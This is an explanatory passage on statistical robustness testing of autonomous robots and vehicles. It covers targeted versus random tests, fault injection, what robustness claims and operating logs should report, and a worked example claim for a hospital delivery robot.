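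Zhao and colleagues derive a condition for when targeted tests are worth the effort. Suppose a robot has one flaw, which causes a failure in a share q of ordinary scenarios, and each targeted test reveals it with probability d. The chance of missing the flaw in t tests is (1 − q)ᵗ with random tests and (1 − d)ᵗ with targeted ones, so targeted tests are better whenever d is larger than q. If q is 1 in 10,000 and d is 1 in 100, the chance of missing the flaw in 500 tests is 95% with random tests and less than 1% with targeted ones. If testers target the wrong conditions, d can fall below q, which makes random tests better.

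Realistic tests can cover rare disasters, which critics say they miss, if testers cause the faults instead of waiting for them. If a power fault disables all of a robot's sensors once in 10,000 hours, a 500-hour pilot has only a 5% chance of including one. But testers can cut the power themselves, measure how often the robot stops safely, and estimate the frequency of the fault separately. Suppose a fleet has worked for 10,000 hours without such a fault, and the robot has stopped safely in all 29 deliberate power cuts. The fault then occurs less than about three times in 10,000 hours and causes harm less than 10% of the time, so the risk is below about 3 × 10⁻⁵ harms per hour.

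No test programme covers a disaster that nobody has thought of. In such a case, the robot depends on general safeguards, such as a separate circuit that halts the motors when sensor data stop arriving. A manufacturer can also deploy a few robots at low speed first, and expand the deployment only as operating hours accumulate.

### What a robustness claim should report

A buyer or regulator can check a robustness claim only if it includes enough detail to repeat the tests and recalculate the risk. It should state:

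- the robot's software version, sensor models, calibration and maximum speed
- the operating domain, with the frequency and duration of each disturbance and the source of those figures
- the sensors affected in each test, the strength of the corruption in physical units, its duration and the moments at which it started
- the pass marks, which the testers should set before they begin
- the numbers of trials, sessions, failures and excluded runs, with simulated and real trials kept apart
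- the upper confidence bound on harm, alongside the rates of task success, safe stops and needless stops
- the weaknesses that the worst-case search found, including any that remain
- the date of the next test, and the changes that would end the claim sooner, such as a software update or a new building

Yang and colleagues also recommend reporting the gap between simulated and real success rates and releasing the outcome of every run. They point out that sensors and their mountings wear without visible signs, so old test results gradually become less useful.

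Operating logs need similar detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that decides whether a driverless car should brake. The monitor makes 50,000 decisions with four errors: two needless interventions and two missed hazards. A log that recorded only "four failures" would hide the difference between the two kinds of error. The paper shows that such coarse data can make even an assessor who tries to be cautious dangerously overconfident in the software. A better log records every decision with its inputs, the software version and the conditions. Even then, a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the car needed to brake, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't.

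Part of an invented claim for the delivery robot might read as follows. The robot caused no harm in 600 real glare trials, ten on each of 60 days, at up to 1 metre per second in the hospital's main building. With a correlation of 0.02 between trials on the same day, these are equivalent to about 508 independent trials, so the chance of harm per glare episode is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. At 20 episodes per 1,000 hours, glare causes fewer than 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ harms per hour. The claim does not cover glass doors that are missing from the map, and it no longer applies once the navigation software changes.
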